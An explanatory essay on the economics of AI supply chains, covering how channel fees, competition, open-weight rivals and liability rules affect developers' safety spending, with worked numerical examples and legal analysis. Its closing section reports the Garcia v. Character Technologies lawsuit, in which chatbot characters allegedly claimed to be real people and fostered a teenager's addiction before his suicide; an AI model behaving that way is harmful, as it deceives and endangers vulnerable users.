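Suppose that skipping some safety tests would save a developer $10 million. If customers found out, the developer would lose buyers who bring in $2 million a year and cost $500,000 a year to serve. It would therefore lose $1.5 million in profit every year, starting next year. At an interest rate of 10%, that permanent loss is equivalent to losing $15 million today, which is more than the tests cost, so the developer runs them. If an intermediary keeps 16% of the sales, the lost profit falls to $1.18 million a year, worth $11.8 million today, and the developer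 still runs the tests. If the intermediary keeps 35%, the lost profit falls to $800,000 a year, worth $8 million today, and the developer saves money by skipping them. A higher fee can therefore remove the financial reason to run the tests at all, whereas in the earlier example it reduced the safety budget gradually.

A developer with low running costs has more to lose when a customer leaves, because it saves little by no longer serving them. The prospect of losing customers gives a developer a reason to invest in safety only if customers eventually learn about a failure and blame the right firm. Someone who gets dangerous advice from a wrapper product may not know which developer trained the model, and the wrapper firm may have changed suppliers since. If customers leave the wrapper firm but it keeps buying from the same developer for its other products, the developer loses only part of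 the firm's business.

### Expert buyers and a shared brand

Companies that buy models in bulk are often better judges of safety than individual users. A hospital can have pharmacists test a chatbot with hundreds of questions before any patient sees it, which no patient could reasonably do. It can also refuse to buy a model that lacks certain safeguards. Such a buyer can therefore detect and reward safety improvements that individual users would miss.

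In the worked example, suppose expert buyers will pay 30√*x* for safety instead of 20√*x*. With a 16% fee and no change in volume, the developer then spends $159 million on safety, compared with the $100 million it would spend if it sold directly to less expert customers. Buyers would have to pay about 19% more for safety to offset the fee.

But expert buyers mostly demand protection for themselves. A hospital will pay to avoid wrong doses, leaked records and bad publicity. It has much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help a stranger write scam messages, since its own staff won't send them. Their extra demand for safety may therefore do little to protect third parties.

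A developer's concern for its brand also counteracts the fee's effect on safety spending. If Claude gives dangerous advice in another company's app and news reports name Claude, Anthropic may lose customers everywhere, including direct customers, who pay no channel fee. Suppose that each dollar of harm costs the developer 30 cents in lost direct sales. This adds 3√*x* to its gain from safety training and, with a 16% fee, raises its spending from $71 million to $98 million. The effect is strongest when the downstream firm advertises which model it uses, and it disappears if nobody can trace the harm to the developer.

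Protecting its brand doesn't always give a developer a reason to invest more in safety, because a model that refuses too many harmless requests can also damage the developer's reputation. Customers run into needless refusals far more often than they hear about disasters.

### Which assumptions decide the result

The most important assumption in the worked example is that one safety budget protects any amount of use. This is roughly true of training, but staff who investigate suspicious accounts can handle only a limited number. If protection costs twice as much when use doubles, a developer facing a 16% fee spends $141 million to protect the doubled use, or $71 million per original volume. That is the same level of protection as if the intermediary had brought in no new users. Wider reach therefore increases the incentive to invest in training much more than the incentive to invest in case-by-case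 work.

The fee's effect also depends on how safety increases sales. The example assumes that customers pay a higher price for the same amount of use. If they use the model more instead, the developer must pay to serve the extra use, and the fee is taken from revenue before that cost is deducted. At Anthropic's serving costs of about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, a 16% fee cuts what the developer keeps by 19%, and a 35% fee cuts it by 41%. The fraction of new customers needed to offset the fee rises to the same 19% and 41%.

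The results above depend on the intermediary taking a percentage of each sale. A fixed annual fee would not change the developer's return on an additional dollar of safety spending, as long as the developer still found the deal worthwhile. If the two sides bargain over the price, as in Tsoy's model of a developer with several competing buyers, the developer's share may depend on how much it has invested.

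The square roots affect the size of the changes but not their direction. If the benefits of spending level off more quickly, as with the fourth root of *x*, a 16% fee cuts spending by about 21% instead of 29%. If they level off more slowly, as with *x* to the power of three-quarters, the fee cuts spending by half. Nobody has measured this curve for AI safety, so the dollar amounts in the example can't be used as forecasts.

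Finally, the example assumes that new users are as risky as existing ones. Suppose the intermediary doubles the volume of use but attracts enough scammers to triple the third-party harm that safety training can prevent. The socially optimal safety spending then rises to $1,225 million instead of $900 million. The developer still spends $282 million, because the additional victims aren't its customers.

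## What happens when one developer supplies many competing firms?

When a marketplace keeps a fixed percentage, the developer receives a known share of each sale. Many downstream firms instead negotiate a price and compete for the same customers. Tsoy models a market in which one developer supplies a language model to several rival firms, and both the developer and the firms can pay to make it safer.

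In Tsoy's example, competing travel agencies use the model as a customer service chatbot. The chatbot lowers their costs, but it may give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. That would damage the agency's reputation without directly harming the developer.

### Four decisions, in order

1. The developer decides how much safety training to pay for.
2. Each agency negotiates an access fee with the developer.
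3. Each agency decides whether to make a top-up investment, in this case further safety training on its own data.
4. The agencies choose how much to sell, and prices adjust until everything sells. This is the Cournot model of competition, named after the economist who studied the makers of brass.

By the time the agencies negotiate, the developer has spent its safety budget and can't get the money back. An agency can therefore bargain for a share of the benefit without paying any of the cost, which economists call a hold-up problem.

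Tsoy uses k for a firm's top-up, not for a safety feature as in *I(k)*. The main symbols are listed below, with illustrative values for an example with ten agencies because Tsoy gives only formulas.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| m | Number of competing firms | 10 |
| n | Developer's safety data, where 1 means no spending beyond the model's baseline | Developer chooses |
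| k | One firm's top-up, in units of its own safety data | Firm chooses |
| ρ | How well the developer's data transfer to a firm's task, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| λ_p and λ | Cost of a unit of data to the developer and to a firm | $10,000 each |
| β | How quickly accident costs fall as safety data accumulate | 1 |
| φ | Developer's bargaining power, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| γ | Substitutability, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones | 0.5 |

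A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b determines how much imperfect safety training adds to that cost. The sum k + n^ρ is the final safety level of the firm's product. When ρ is 0.5, the developer's contribution is the square root of the amount of data it supplies, so 25 units from the developer add as much safety as five units from the agency. An agency's own data are worth more because they match its customers' questions more closely.

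When β is 1, doubling the safety level halves the extra cost. Tsoy takes the shape of this curve from neural scaling laws, the observed patterns in how a model's errors decline as its training data grow.

### How much the firms add

An agency weighs the cost of more data against the profit it would lose to accidents. If A is the profit a firm loses when its unit cost rises by one, accidents cost the firm A × b / (k + n^ρ)^β. The agency adds data until the next unit would save it less than λ. This happens at a safety level of

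k_m = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

The firm's top-up is therefore

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

Each firm has a target, k_m, and buys whatever part of it the developer hasn't supplied. If the target is 10 and the developer's training is worth 2.5, the firm buys the remaining 7.5. If the training is worth 10 or more, the firm buys nothing.

### How much the developer recovers

While the firms are still adding their own training data, extra training by the developer saves them money by reducing the data they need, but it doesn't make their products safer. The developer recovers part of this saving through the access fee. Each firm bargains separately with the developer, taking the other firms' deals as given, and the developer gets a fraction φ of the gain from each deal.

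The type of fee also affects how much the agency loses by paying it. Tsoy's subscription fee covers the cost of running the model and adds a fixed sum, so each dollar added to that sum costs the agency exactly one dollar. A per-token fee raises the agency's cost on every sale, so the agency sells less and its rivals sell more. As a result, it loses more than a dollar of profit for each dollar the developer receives ($1.23 in the example).

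Let r be what the developer receives for each dollar of profit that the fee costs the firm. Then r is 1 under subscription fees and about 0.81 under per-token fees. The developer's choice is

n* = max(1, min(n_b, n_s))

where

n_s = (m φ r ρ λ / λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ))

n_b = (m φ r ρ β b A / λ_p)^(1/(1+ρβ))

The first formula, n_s, applies while firms are topping up, when the developer's reward is a share of their savings on data. The second, n_b, applies once they have stopped, when the reward is a share of the accidents avoided. If neither reward covers the cost, the developer stays at the baseline of 1.

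### Ten travel agencies

If the developer adds one more unit of data, each agency's safety level rises by about 1/(2√n), so each agency can buy that much less data of its own. Together the ten agencies save 5/√n units. A unit costs the same for everyone, so the joint profit of the developer and the agencies is highest where 5/√n = 1, which gives n = 25.

Under subscription fees, the developer receives half the saving, so it stops investing where 2.5/√n = 1, at n = 6.25. Under per-token fees, it receives about 41%, so it stops at about n = 4.1.

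These three results hold if the agencies' target is above 5, because otherwise they would stop topping up before the developer reached 25. The table uses a target of 10.

| | Developer's level, n | Developer spends | Each agency spends | Everyone spends | Final safety level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training by the developer | 1 | $0 | $90,000 | $900,000 | 10 |
| Per-token fees | 4.1 | $31,000 | $80,000 | $828,000 | 10 |
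| Subscription fees | 6.25 | $52,500 | $75,000 | $802,500 | 10 |
| Best for joint profit, given the top-ups | 25 | $240,000 | $50,000 | $740,000 | 10 |

The developer chooses a quarter of the best level under subscription fees and about a sixth under per-token fees. The final safety level is still 10 in every row, but the shortfall wastes money because ten agencies each pay for protection that the developer could have provided once for all of them.

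The waste is also smaller than one might expect from the developer's shortfall. Under subscription fees, the group spends $62,500 more than it needs to, or about 8%. If the agencies' target were 20 instead of 10, the waste would still be $62,500, but less than 4% of the total.

Tsoy describes this as a collective-action problem. The agencies would gain as a group if they paid the developer for more training, but each negotiates alone, and an agency that paid extra would subsidise its rivals.

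A cloud marketplace between the developer and the agencies would increase the duplication. If the marketplace kept 16% of the access fees, the developer's level would fall from 6.25 to 4.4 by the same calculation, and a 35% fee would reduce it to 2.6. The agencies would still top up to 10, whereas in the earlier channel-fee example nobody made up the difference, so lower spending by the developer meant less safety.

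### When the shortfall makes products less safe

The duplication result holds only if firms can do the developer's work themselves. Tsoy doesn't analyse a safety feature that only the developer can provide, but we can infer what would happen from the model by setting the firms' top-up for that feature to zero. We can treat the feature on its own because one extension shows that the results apply separately to each of several safety properties, each with its own spending and accident costs.

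The developer's training then determines the final safety level. With the numbers above and subscription fees, the developer would choose n_b, about 40, and the final level would be 6.3, compared with 5.9 under per-token fees. The agencies would still like a level of 10 at the price of their own data, but they can't buy it.

Whether 6.3 is too low depends on the benchmark. Tsoy's main measure of welfare adds the firms' and the developer's profits to the benefit customers get from the products. The best level by that measure is about 7.8, so 6.3 is too low. But the level that maximises joint profit is 5. The developer exceeds that level because each agency will pay extra to avoid falling behind its rivals, even though the agencies as a group don't gain from outspending one another.

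This inference matters for comparing *I(k)* and *D(k)*. A weaker incentive for the developer leaves users with less protection when downstream firms can't add the features themselves, but mainly makes the same protection more expensive when they can.

Even when firms can add to the developer's investment, they may not make up the whole shortfall. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) presents an earlier model in which a developer and a specialist firm first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then invests in the AI model's performance, and the specialist adds to it.

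Suppose the developer gets 80% of the revenue and has the same costs as the specialist. With the simplest cost curves in that model, the developer contributes 0.4 units of performance and the specialist adds 0.1. If the developer's costs double, it contributes only 0.2 and the specialist still adds 0.1, so total performance falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

The two models differ because they assume different costs and benefits. In Tsoy's model, every unit of data costs a firm the same, but each is worth less than the one before, so the firm buys data until it reaches a target amount. In this version of *Fine-Tuning Games*, every unit of performance earns the same revenue, but each costs more to add than the last, so the specialist adds a fixed amount whatever the developer has done.

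Real firms probably fall somewhere in between. An agency can cheaply collect examples of common questions, but rare and awkward ones are harder to find. Suppose the cost of its next unit of data rises steadily from zero and reaches $10,000 at 7.5 units. The agency would still top up to 10 when the developer chose 6.25. If the developer chose 25, the agency would add 6.1 units and reach 11.1. In this variation, the developer's shortfall both wastes money and lowers final safety by about a tenth.

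### Does competition make products safer?

Tsoy finds that competition generally leads firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A firm that has fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can win customers from its rivals. Most of what it gains from those customers is lost by its rivals, so the industry as a whole gains much less.

In the example, if the developer and the agencies agreed on their safety spending and fees but still competed for customers, the final safety level would be 5. The developer would buy all the data and the agencies would add nothing. Without that agreement, competition doubles the level to 10, even though the developer spends far less.

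This doesn't mean that more competition always makes products safer. The next table shows results for different numbers of agencies in a market of the same size, with subscription fees.

| Number of agencies | Developer's level, n | What it adds to each product, √n | Each agency's top-up | Final safety level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| 10 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 25 | 5 | 2.7 | 7.7 |
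| 50 | 47 | 6.9 | 0 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 49 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

With more agencies, each one serves fewer customers and loses less from an unsafe chatbot, so its target falls. The developer's incentive rises, because one round of training helps more buyers. With about 27 or more agencies, the developer does all the safety work. Laufer and colleagues would call the agencies in the last two rows "free-riders", their term for firms that sell a model without improving it.

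Making the products more similar has a comparable effect. With ten agencies, the target falls from about 16 when their products are unrelated to 10 when γ is 0.5 and 9.3 when γ is 0.9. Similarity lets each agency take more customers from its rivals, which raises the target, but thinner profits outweigh this effect for most of the range. The target rises slightly as the products become almost identical.

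Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, reach a compatible result for quality in general. In their setup, two competing firms pay a developer to fine-tune its model on their data. Customers respond to differences in price and quality between the two firms' products, and the strength of each response is a separate parameter.

If the developer's prices stay fixed, stronger price competition leads both firms to buy less fine-tuning, because at lower prices they earn less from each customer that better quality attracts. Stronger competition over quality leads them to buy more. If the developer can change its prices, it charges less for fine-tuning when price competition intensifies. This offsets some of the decline in fine-tuning, and can outweigh it when data and computing are expensive.

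This is a useful check on Tsoy's result because it separates two kinds of competition. Travel agencies have less reason to pay for a safer chatbot when they compete on price, and more reason when their customers compare chatbots. Customers can rarely compare safety, so the price effect is probably stronger for many safety features. Neither model has been fitted to data from real firms.

The model by Qian and colleagues also suggests a possible conflict of interest. In Tsoy's model, the developer earns nothing directly from the agencies' top-ups. But if it sells them the fine-tuning, it could sell more by leaving gaps in its own training. Qian and colleagues don't study this incentive because they treat the quality of the developer's original model as given.

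### Rival developers and open-weight models

So far the agencies have had only one possible supplier. Tsoy sketches what happens if another developer offers a similar model. An agency can then threaten to switch, so the developer has to accept a lower fee. Its safety investment stays the same, because the threat reduces its income by a fixed amount whatever it has spent on safety, so it still receives the same share of each extra dollar it saves the agencies.

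This result holds only if something makes it hard for agencies to switch developers. If nothing did, the developers would cut their prices until none made a profit, and in Tsoy's account they would leave the market until only one remained. Switching might be hard because an agency has built software around one model, or because a rival developer lacks spare computing capacity.

A rival that hasn't yet entered the market is a milder threat, because it would have to recover the cost of its safety data from its first customer. If such a rival promises the same safety level as the developer in the example, the developer can still collect $262,500 from the ten agencies for safety training that cost $52,500. With only two agencies and equal bargaining power, the developer would just break even, or would stop investing.

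Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, examine what makes it hard for firms to switch developers. In their model, a firm that adapts a developer's model learns its quirks, which makes the same model cheaper to adapt next time. The developer can publish tools and technical information that help the firm, but a rival developer's future customers can use them too.

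When this learning is moderately strong, the developer holds back information to stop the firm from switching. When it is very strong, the developer charges less at first so that the firm uses the model heavily and becomes attached to it. Competition therefore affects what the developer shares as well as what it charges. If the same logic applies to safety tools, a developer might withhold material that would make its customers' top-ups cheaper, because a rival's customers could use it too. This is an inference, since Xu and colleagues model adaptation in general rather than safety tools in particular.

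Market evidence suggests that switching is easy for some firms and hard for others. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on the router OpenRouter commonly use several models at once. Some new models drew most of their use from rivals, while others mostly attracted new users. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same router, found that overall demand responded only weakly to price, although hobbyists and some automated systems moved to cheaper models. Router customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so these studies probably understate the obstacles other firms face.

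Limited capacity can also be an obstacle. In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones, and had to pause new subscriptions because it couldn't meet demand (Taboga 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*).

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Tsoy treats such models as another alternative that reduces the developer's fee without changing its safety investment. Suppose an open-weight model matches the developer's in everything except the extra safety training. An agency using it would need to buy nine units of data to reach its target of 10, compared with 7.5 with the developer's model.

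Safety training is then the only thing the developer can charge extra for, and it saves each agency 1.5 units, or $15,000. Under subscription fees, the developer gets half of this saving from each of the ten agencies, or $75,000 in total, and has $22,500 left after paying for its safety data. If it chose the level of safety training that is best for joint profit, it would collect $200,000 and spend $240,000, losing $40,000.

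Agencies that switch to the open-weight model reach the same final safety level as before if they were already adding their own safety work to the developer's. In a market with 50 agencies, where the developer does all the safety work, switching would lower the final level from 6.9 to about 5.1.

The assumption of an equally good open-weight model is a strong one. Taboga finds that use of open-weight models rose sharply in the 18 months after DeepSeek R1 appeared in January 2025, but use of closed models grew too. Customers also pay for reliable service, contracts they trust and products that fit their other software. A developer with these advantages can charge for them as well as for its safety training.

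### Harm outside the firms' accounts

The market's safety level of 10 is slightly above the 9.7 that would be best by Tsoy's main welfare measure. This measure excludes direct harm to customers from accidents, so the gap doesn't mean travel agencies should spend less on safety. If a traveller misses a refund after bad advice, the measure counts only the money the agency loses as a result.

An extension adds this harm. If each accident that training can prevent costs customers as much as it costs the agency, the best level of safety investment rises to about 13.2, and the agencies' target of 10 becomes too low. But Tsoy points out that a safer model also lowers the agencies' costs, so they sell more, and each sale may bring some harm that training can't prevent. If most harm is of this kind, the best level can fall.

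The model also leaves out third parties, such as people cheated by a criminal who uses a chatbot to impersonate a travel agency. Their losses affect the agencies' target and the fee the agencies will pay only if those losses cost one of the firms money.

The model assumes that accident costs grow steadily with use and fall predictably with more data. This is plausible for bad booking advice but not for the catastrophic risks that Tsoy excludes, such as help with a biological weapon. A single failure of that kind could cause more damage than any firm could pay for. Another extension makes the developer liable for accidents.

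Treating all the firms as identical hides some differences in protection. Suppose five of the ten agencies have a target of 10 and the other five have a target of 2. Under subscription fees, the developer would choose a level of about 5, which adds 2.2 to each product. The cautious agencies would top up to 10, but the others would add nothing, so their customers would depend entirely on the developer. If the developer cut its safety spending, those customers could end up with a less safe product, even though their agency could supply the feature itself.

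The formulas also assume that neither the savings from the model nor the cost of accidents is large compared with the firms' profits, so every agency stays in business. If adopting the model or making it safer could drive a rival out of the market, an agency might invest much more to do that, or leave the market itself.

When the agencies negotiate the fee, they also know how much safety training the developer has done. If they couldn't check, they would refuse to pay extra for it, and the developer in the model would lose its only reason to invest.

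## Does it matter who pays for harm?

In the travel agency example, accidents cost the agencies money but cost the developer nothing. An extension of Tsoy's model shows that moving an existing cost from the agencies to the developer may change nothing except the fee, so it may not lead the developer to do more safety training.

### How the fee can undo the law

Suppose chatbot accidents cost an agency 10 cents per booking, and a new law makes the developer pay 4 of those cents. The developer raises its fee by 4 cents per booking to cover the new cost, so the agency still pays 10 cents in total. Both firms have as much to gain from safety training as before. This is a version of the Coase theorem in economics. If two parties can bargain freely, legal liability affects how they divide the money but not what they do.

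Tsoy derives the result only for per-token fees. It also requires the agency and the developer to agree on the fee and the agency's top-up safety investment at the same time, as they do in the extension. In the basic model, each agency chose its top-up after negotiating the fee. If the agency still did so in the extension, it would protect itself only against the 6 cents it still had to pay, and the final safety level would fall from 10 to about 7.7 by Tsoy's formula for the agencies' target.

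The result also applies only to costs that one of the firms already bears. If a court makes the developer pay for losses that travellers used to bear, the firms face a new cost, and this can raise or lower their safety spending. They gain more from each accident they prevent, but they also earn less from each booking, so they have less business to protect.

Suppose there is a $50 gap between the most any customer would pay for a booking and what the booking costs to provide, and an AI model with only baseline safety training adds 50 cents of accident costs. A new liability adds another 25 cents that training can reduce and $1 that it can't. The agencies' target then rises from 10 to about 12.1. The target would fall only if the part that training can't reduce exceeded about $17, a third of the gap. At $20, for example, it would fall to about 9.5. Unavoidable costs that large seem unlikely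 for bad booking advice, so in this economic model added liability should usually lead to more safety training.

Who pays for harm is irrelevant only if the developer and the intermediary can both pay, bargain over price and safety effort, and foresee the harm. In real supply chains, each of these conditions often fails.

### Firms that can't pay

Friedman (2025) explains in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that a firm is judgment-proof when it can't pay the full damages it owes. Such a firm has little reason to prevent losses beyond what it can pay, because its victims bear the rest.

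Suppose a wrapper firm with $2 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 million of harm, and an age check costing $100,000 a year would remove the risk. The check prevents $200,000 of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. But the firm can't lose more than its $2 million, so the check saves the firm only $20,000 a year, and the firm doesn't buy it.

The law could make the developer pay the missing $18 million. The developer would then expect to lose $180,000 a year by serving this firm, so it could offer a discount between $80,000 and $180,000 to have the age check installed, and both firms would come out ahead. This works only if the developer can confirm that the check exists and keeps working. An earlier model by the economists Hay and Spier supports the same idea for ordinary products. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026)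 summarises their result: users alone should be liable if they can pay and can see how safe the product is, but it may help to make manufacturers pay what users can't.

A developer can be judgment-proof too. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, about nine times what Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading. He proposes that if one frontier developer caused a catastrophe it couldn't pay for, the others should cover the remainder. Riskier firms would pay more, under a formula that might use computing power, model size and AI revenue. Each developer would then have a reason to watch its rivals and share safety tools with them.

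Under Friedman's scheme, frontier developers would pay for part of the damage a rival causes, but only after the responsible firm has exhausted its own money. This condition is his main answer to the objection that developers might take more risks if their rivals share the bill, since the responsible firm would still lose everything it has. He concedes that the scheme needs courts that find developers liable. Because it applies to frontier developers, it would not cover harm caused by a wrapper firm with $2 million in assets unless the law held the developer responsible for that harm.

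### Terms that nobody negotiates

Tsoy's developer bargains with each agency separately, but many firms that build on a model can't bargain with its developer. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, companies that sell AI agents (products that carry out tasks on a customer's behalf) tell their customers that they buy access to a model on the developer's standard business terms and have "no realistic ability to negotiate them". If they promise a customer that the agent will behave well and it doesn't, they may owe compensation and have no matching claim against the developer.

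A standard price can still include the cost of liability, but only on average. Suppose half of all wrapper firms are careless and each cause $9,000 of claims against the developer a year, while the careful half each cause $1,000. A developer that charges every firm the same has to add $5,000 to each fee. A careless firm could become careful for $2,000, which would save the developer $8,000, but the firm's own fee would barely change. It therefore stays careless unless it has to pay for the harm itself.

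Software providers and their customers had a similar argument over cloud failures. According to Mondaq, providers once tried to exclude these failures from their promises, or to limit compensation to whatever they recovered from the cloud company. Customers objected that the provider had chosen the cloud and built its product around it. The two sides eventually shared the responsibility, and providers covered their part with backup systems, insurance and higher prices.

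This may be harder to repeat for AI. A cloud failure mostly takes a service offline or exposes its data, and engineers learned to plan for both. A change to a model can alter a product's decisions while the service keeps running. Mondaq gives the example of an agent that reads a complaint, checks the account and issues a credit. If the developer retunes the model, the agent may start making different decisions, and the firm that sells the agent often gets no more notice than anyone else. Neither the developer nor the firm can set a price for a change that it doesn't foresee.

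Some ways of dividing risk favour the customer. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers if copyright holders sue them over material its AI software generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit Microsoft to preventing infringement, since it would pay for any failure. Large buyers may also get rights directly from the developer, such as audits or compensation for certain claims, though individual negotiation isn't always feasible, according to Mondaq.

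A contract can also cap what one side owes the other. Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples spends $5,000 a month on a model, and its contract limits the developer's liability to a year's fees, or $60,000. A wrong dose costs the hospital $2 million. If better training lowered the probability of that accident by 0.1 percentage points, it would reduce their combined expected losses by $2,000, but because of the cap, the developer would save only $60 of that. The hospital would pay up to $1,940 for the improvement if it could see it, but if it can't, the developer gains only the $60.

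### When the buyer can't see the investment

De Chiara and colleagues build their model around this hidden investment. They ask whether the developer or the professional who uses the AI should pay when it hallucinates, meaning that it gives a confident, plausible, but false answer.

In the paper's leading example, a doctor chooses between an established drug and a risky operation. If the numbers behind one of the paper's charts are read as thousands of dollars, the operation is worth $4,000 to the doctor, but in 30% of cases it goes badly, causing $20,000 of harm to the patient and $4,000 of damage to the doctor's reputation. Without further information, the operation isn't worth the risk.

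The AI advises whether to operate. Its advice is correct when it is reliable, but when it hallucinates, its advice is right only half the time, by luck. For $200, the doctor can run a check that catches 80% of hallucinations. The developer starts with the reliability that the general state of technology allows and can pay to improve it, but the doctor can't see whether the developer has paid.

If the doctor pays for harm to patients, he checks the AI's advice whenever checking is worthwhile. But the developer invests nothing in safety, because a more reliable model would look the same to the doctor and sell for the same price. If the developer pays, it invests in safety to avoid damages. The doctor, who now risks only his reputation, never checks the advice and operates whenever the AI recommends surgery.

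The next table applies the paper's numbers and cost formula to four levels of starting reliability. The joint gain is what the doctor and the developer together earn per case after one of them has fully compensated the patient.

| Starting reliability | Does the doctor check, if he is liable? | Joint gain if the doctor is liable | Reliability after investment, if the developer is liable | Joint gain if the developer is liable |
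|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | $200 | No sale | $0 |
| 40% | Yes | $810 | 55% | $600 |
| 80% | Yes | $2,040 | 89% | $2,190 |
| 90% | No | $2,360 | 98% | $2,600 |

When the technology is poor, the doctor should be liable because his checks prevent so much harm. At a starting reliability of 20%, a liable developer would not sell the model, because the damages from careless doctors and the cost of improving the model would together exceed what doctors would pay for it. As the technology improves, there are fewer hallucinations to catch. At 90%, making the doctor liable achieves nothing because he still wouldn't check, while a liable developer would still invest in improving the model. With these numbers, the better choice switches from the doctor to the developer at about 65%.

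This conflicts with Tsoy's result because buyers know different things in the two models. Tsoy's agencies know how much safety training the developer has done when they negotiate, so the developer earns a higher fee for doing more of it, whoever is liable. De Chiara and colleagues find that if the doctor could see the developer's investment, making the doctor liable would lead both of them to behave efficiently. The case for making the developer pay therefore grows stronger as more of its safety work is hidden from its customers.

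Better checking by the doctor can also weaken the developer's incentive to make the AI reliable. A doctor with enough reputation at stake will check the AI's advice even when the developer is liable. If he catches 80% of hallucinations, an extra dollar spent on reliability saves the developer only a fifth as much in damages as it would if he never checked. The developer may then make the AI less reliable than would be best for the two of them together.

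One compromise is to make the developer liable only if the doctor checked. This gives the doctor a strong reason to check, but he may do so only to pass on the blame, and a court would have to establish whether he checked. Once the technology is good enough that he stops checking, the developer is no longer liable and stops investing. Splitting the damages between them gives each some incentive. The best split depends on whether the doctor's care or the developer's investment matters more.

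The model has one developer with no rivals, and the doctor doesn't learn from past cases how reliable the AI is. Both assumptions probably understate how much a developer gains from quality when it isn't liable. The 65% threshold comes from illustrative numbers, so we can't use it to judge whether today's medical chatbots have passed it. Professional tools and consumer apps may need different rules, because a doctor can check an answer but most patients can't. Making patients pay for harm would therefore lead them to take very few extra precautions.

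### Victims outside the contract

A pensioner who loses her savings to a scam written with a chatbot has no contract with the companies that supplied it, so her rights come from tort law, which lets people sue those who harm them through carelessness or dangerous activities. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that in the United States, a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk of injury or property damage, whether or not they have a contract with it. A developer and a wrapper firm can agree which of them will reimburse the other, but their agreement can't take away the victim's claim.

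Many victims never make a claim. Someone whose bank password is stolen may not find out that the thief used AI, let alone which model. If she does, she has to connect her loss to something a particular firm did, and a chain of developers, intermediaries and users makes this harder. Courts may also decide that the developer isn't responsible because the criminal's misuse was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect US states to differ on this, as they do on whether gun makers are liable for shootings.

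If one harm in ten leads to a successful claim, the firms together pay about a tenth of the cost, however they divide it. Tsoy's result about splitting liability would still hold for that tenth, but neither firm would have a financial reason to prevent the other harms. Making claims easier to win might therefore help people like the pensioner more than changing which firm pays.

### Component makers and expert intermediaries

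Courts have long had to decide when a company is responsible for a product that another company finished. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, contains the general American rule. A component maker is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it was substantially involved in integrating the component into the product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

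The rule fits the AI supply chain fairly well. A model that recommends a dangerous dose regardless of its instructions is arguably a defective component. If a sound model becomes dangerous because a wrapper firm tells it to act as a therapist, the developer would be liable only if it helped design the product. A developer that works closely with its customers can therefore take on liability that it would avoid by selling a standard service, even though its help might make their products safer.

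All this assumes that software counts as a product. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found few decisions on the question, and the most common answer was that software isn't a product unless it is part of a physical object.

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, American courts generally allow the maker of a prescription drug to warn the doctor about its risks instead of warning every patient, because the doctor decides whether the drug is suitable. A developer might argue by analogy that it only has to warn the hospital about its model's weaknesses. That argument would be more convincing if a pharmacist reviewed each answer than if the chatbot replied directly to patients. The doctrine also concerns warnings, so it wouldn't normally excuse a defect in the model itself.

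### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of using the chat app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. According to her complaint, he had become addicted to conversations with the app's characters, many of which insisted they were real people. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over.

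The claims against Google tested how far up the supply chain responsibility extends. Garcia's complaint alleges that the founders developed a language model called LaMDA while working at Google, which refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. The founders left to start their own company, and the complaint alleges that Google engineers invented and first built the model behind its app. Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in 2023, and in 2024 it agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's technology and rehired the founders.

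In May 2025, the court allowed most of the case to proceed, including two claims against Google. At that stage, a judge has to assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish whether they are.

One of Garcia's claims was that Google had made a component of the app. The judge said it wouldn't be enough if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's computing. Google denied making the app "or any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Garcia's lawyer called the decision historic because it meant a supplier of the underlying technology could be liable.

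The other claim was that Google had aided and abetted the harm, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. The judge accepted that Google could have known of the danger because its employees had researched the risks its models posed to users. Ordinary services that anyone can buy don't count as substantial help, but Google had allegedly tailored its computing to this customer.

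A developer that sells the same access to everyone would probably be harder to sue for aiding and abetting than Google was. The ruling on knowledge may also discourage companies from studying their models' dangers, since doing so creates evidence that they knew about them. Negligence law gives companies a reason to study those dangers. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that a developer could plausibly be liable for releasing a powerful model without carefully testing how people might misuse it.

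The court also let Garcia sue over the app's design. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) quotes the judge's reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech, which would have blocked all the claims, but the judge wasn't prepared to treat the words as speech at that stage.

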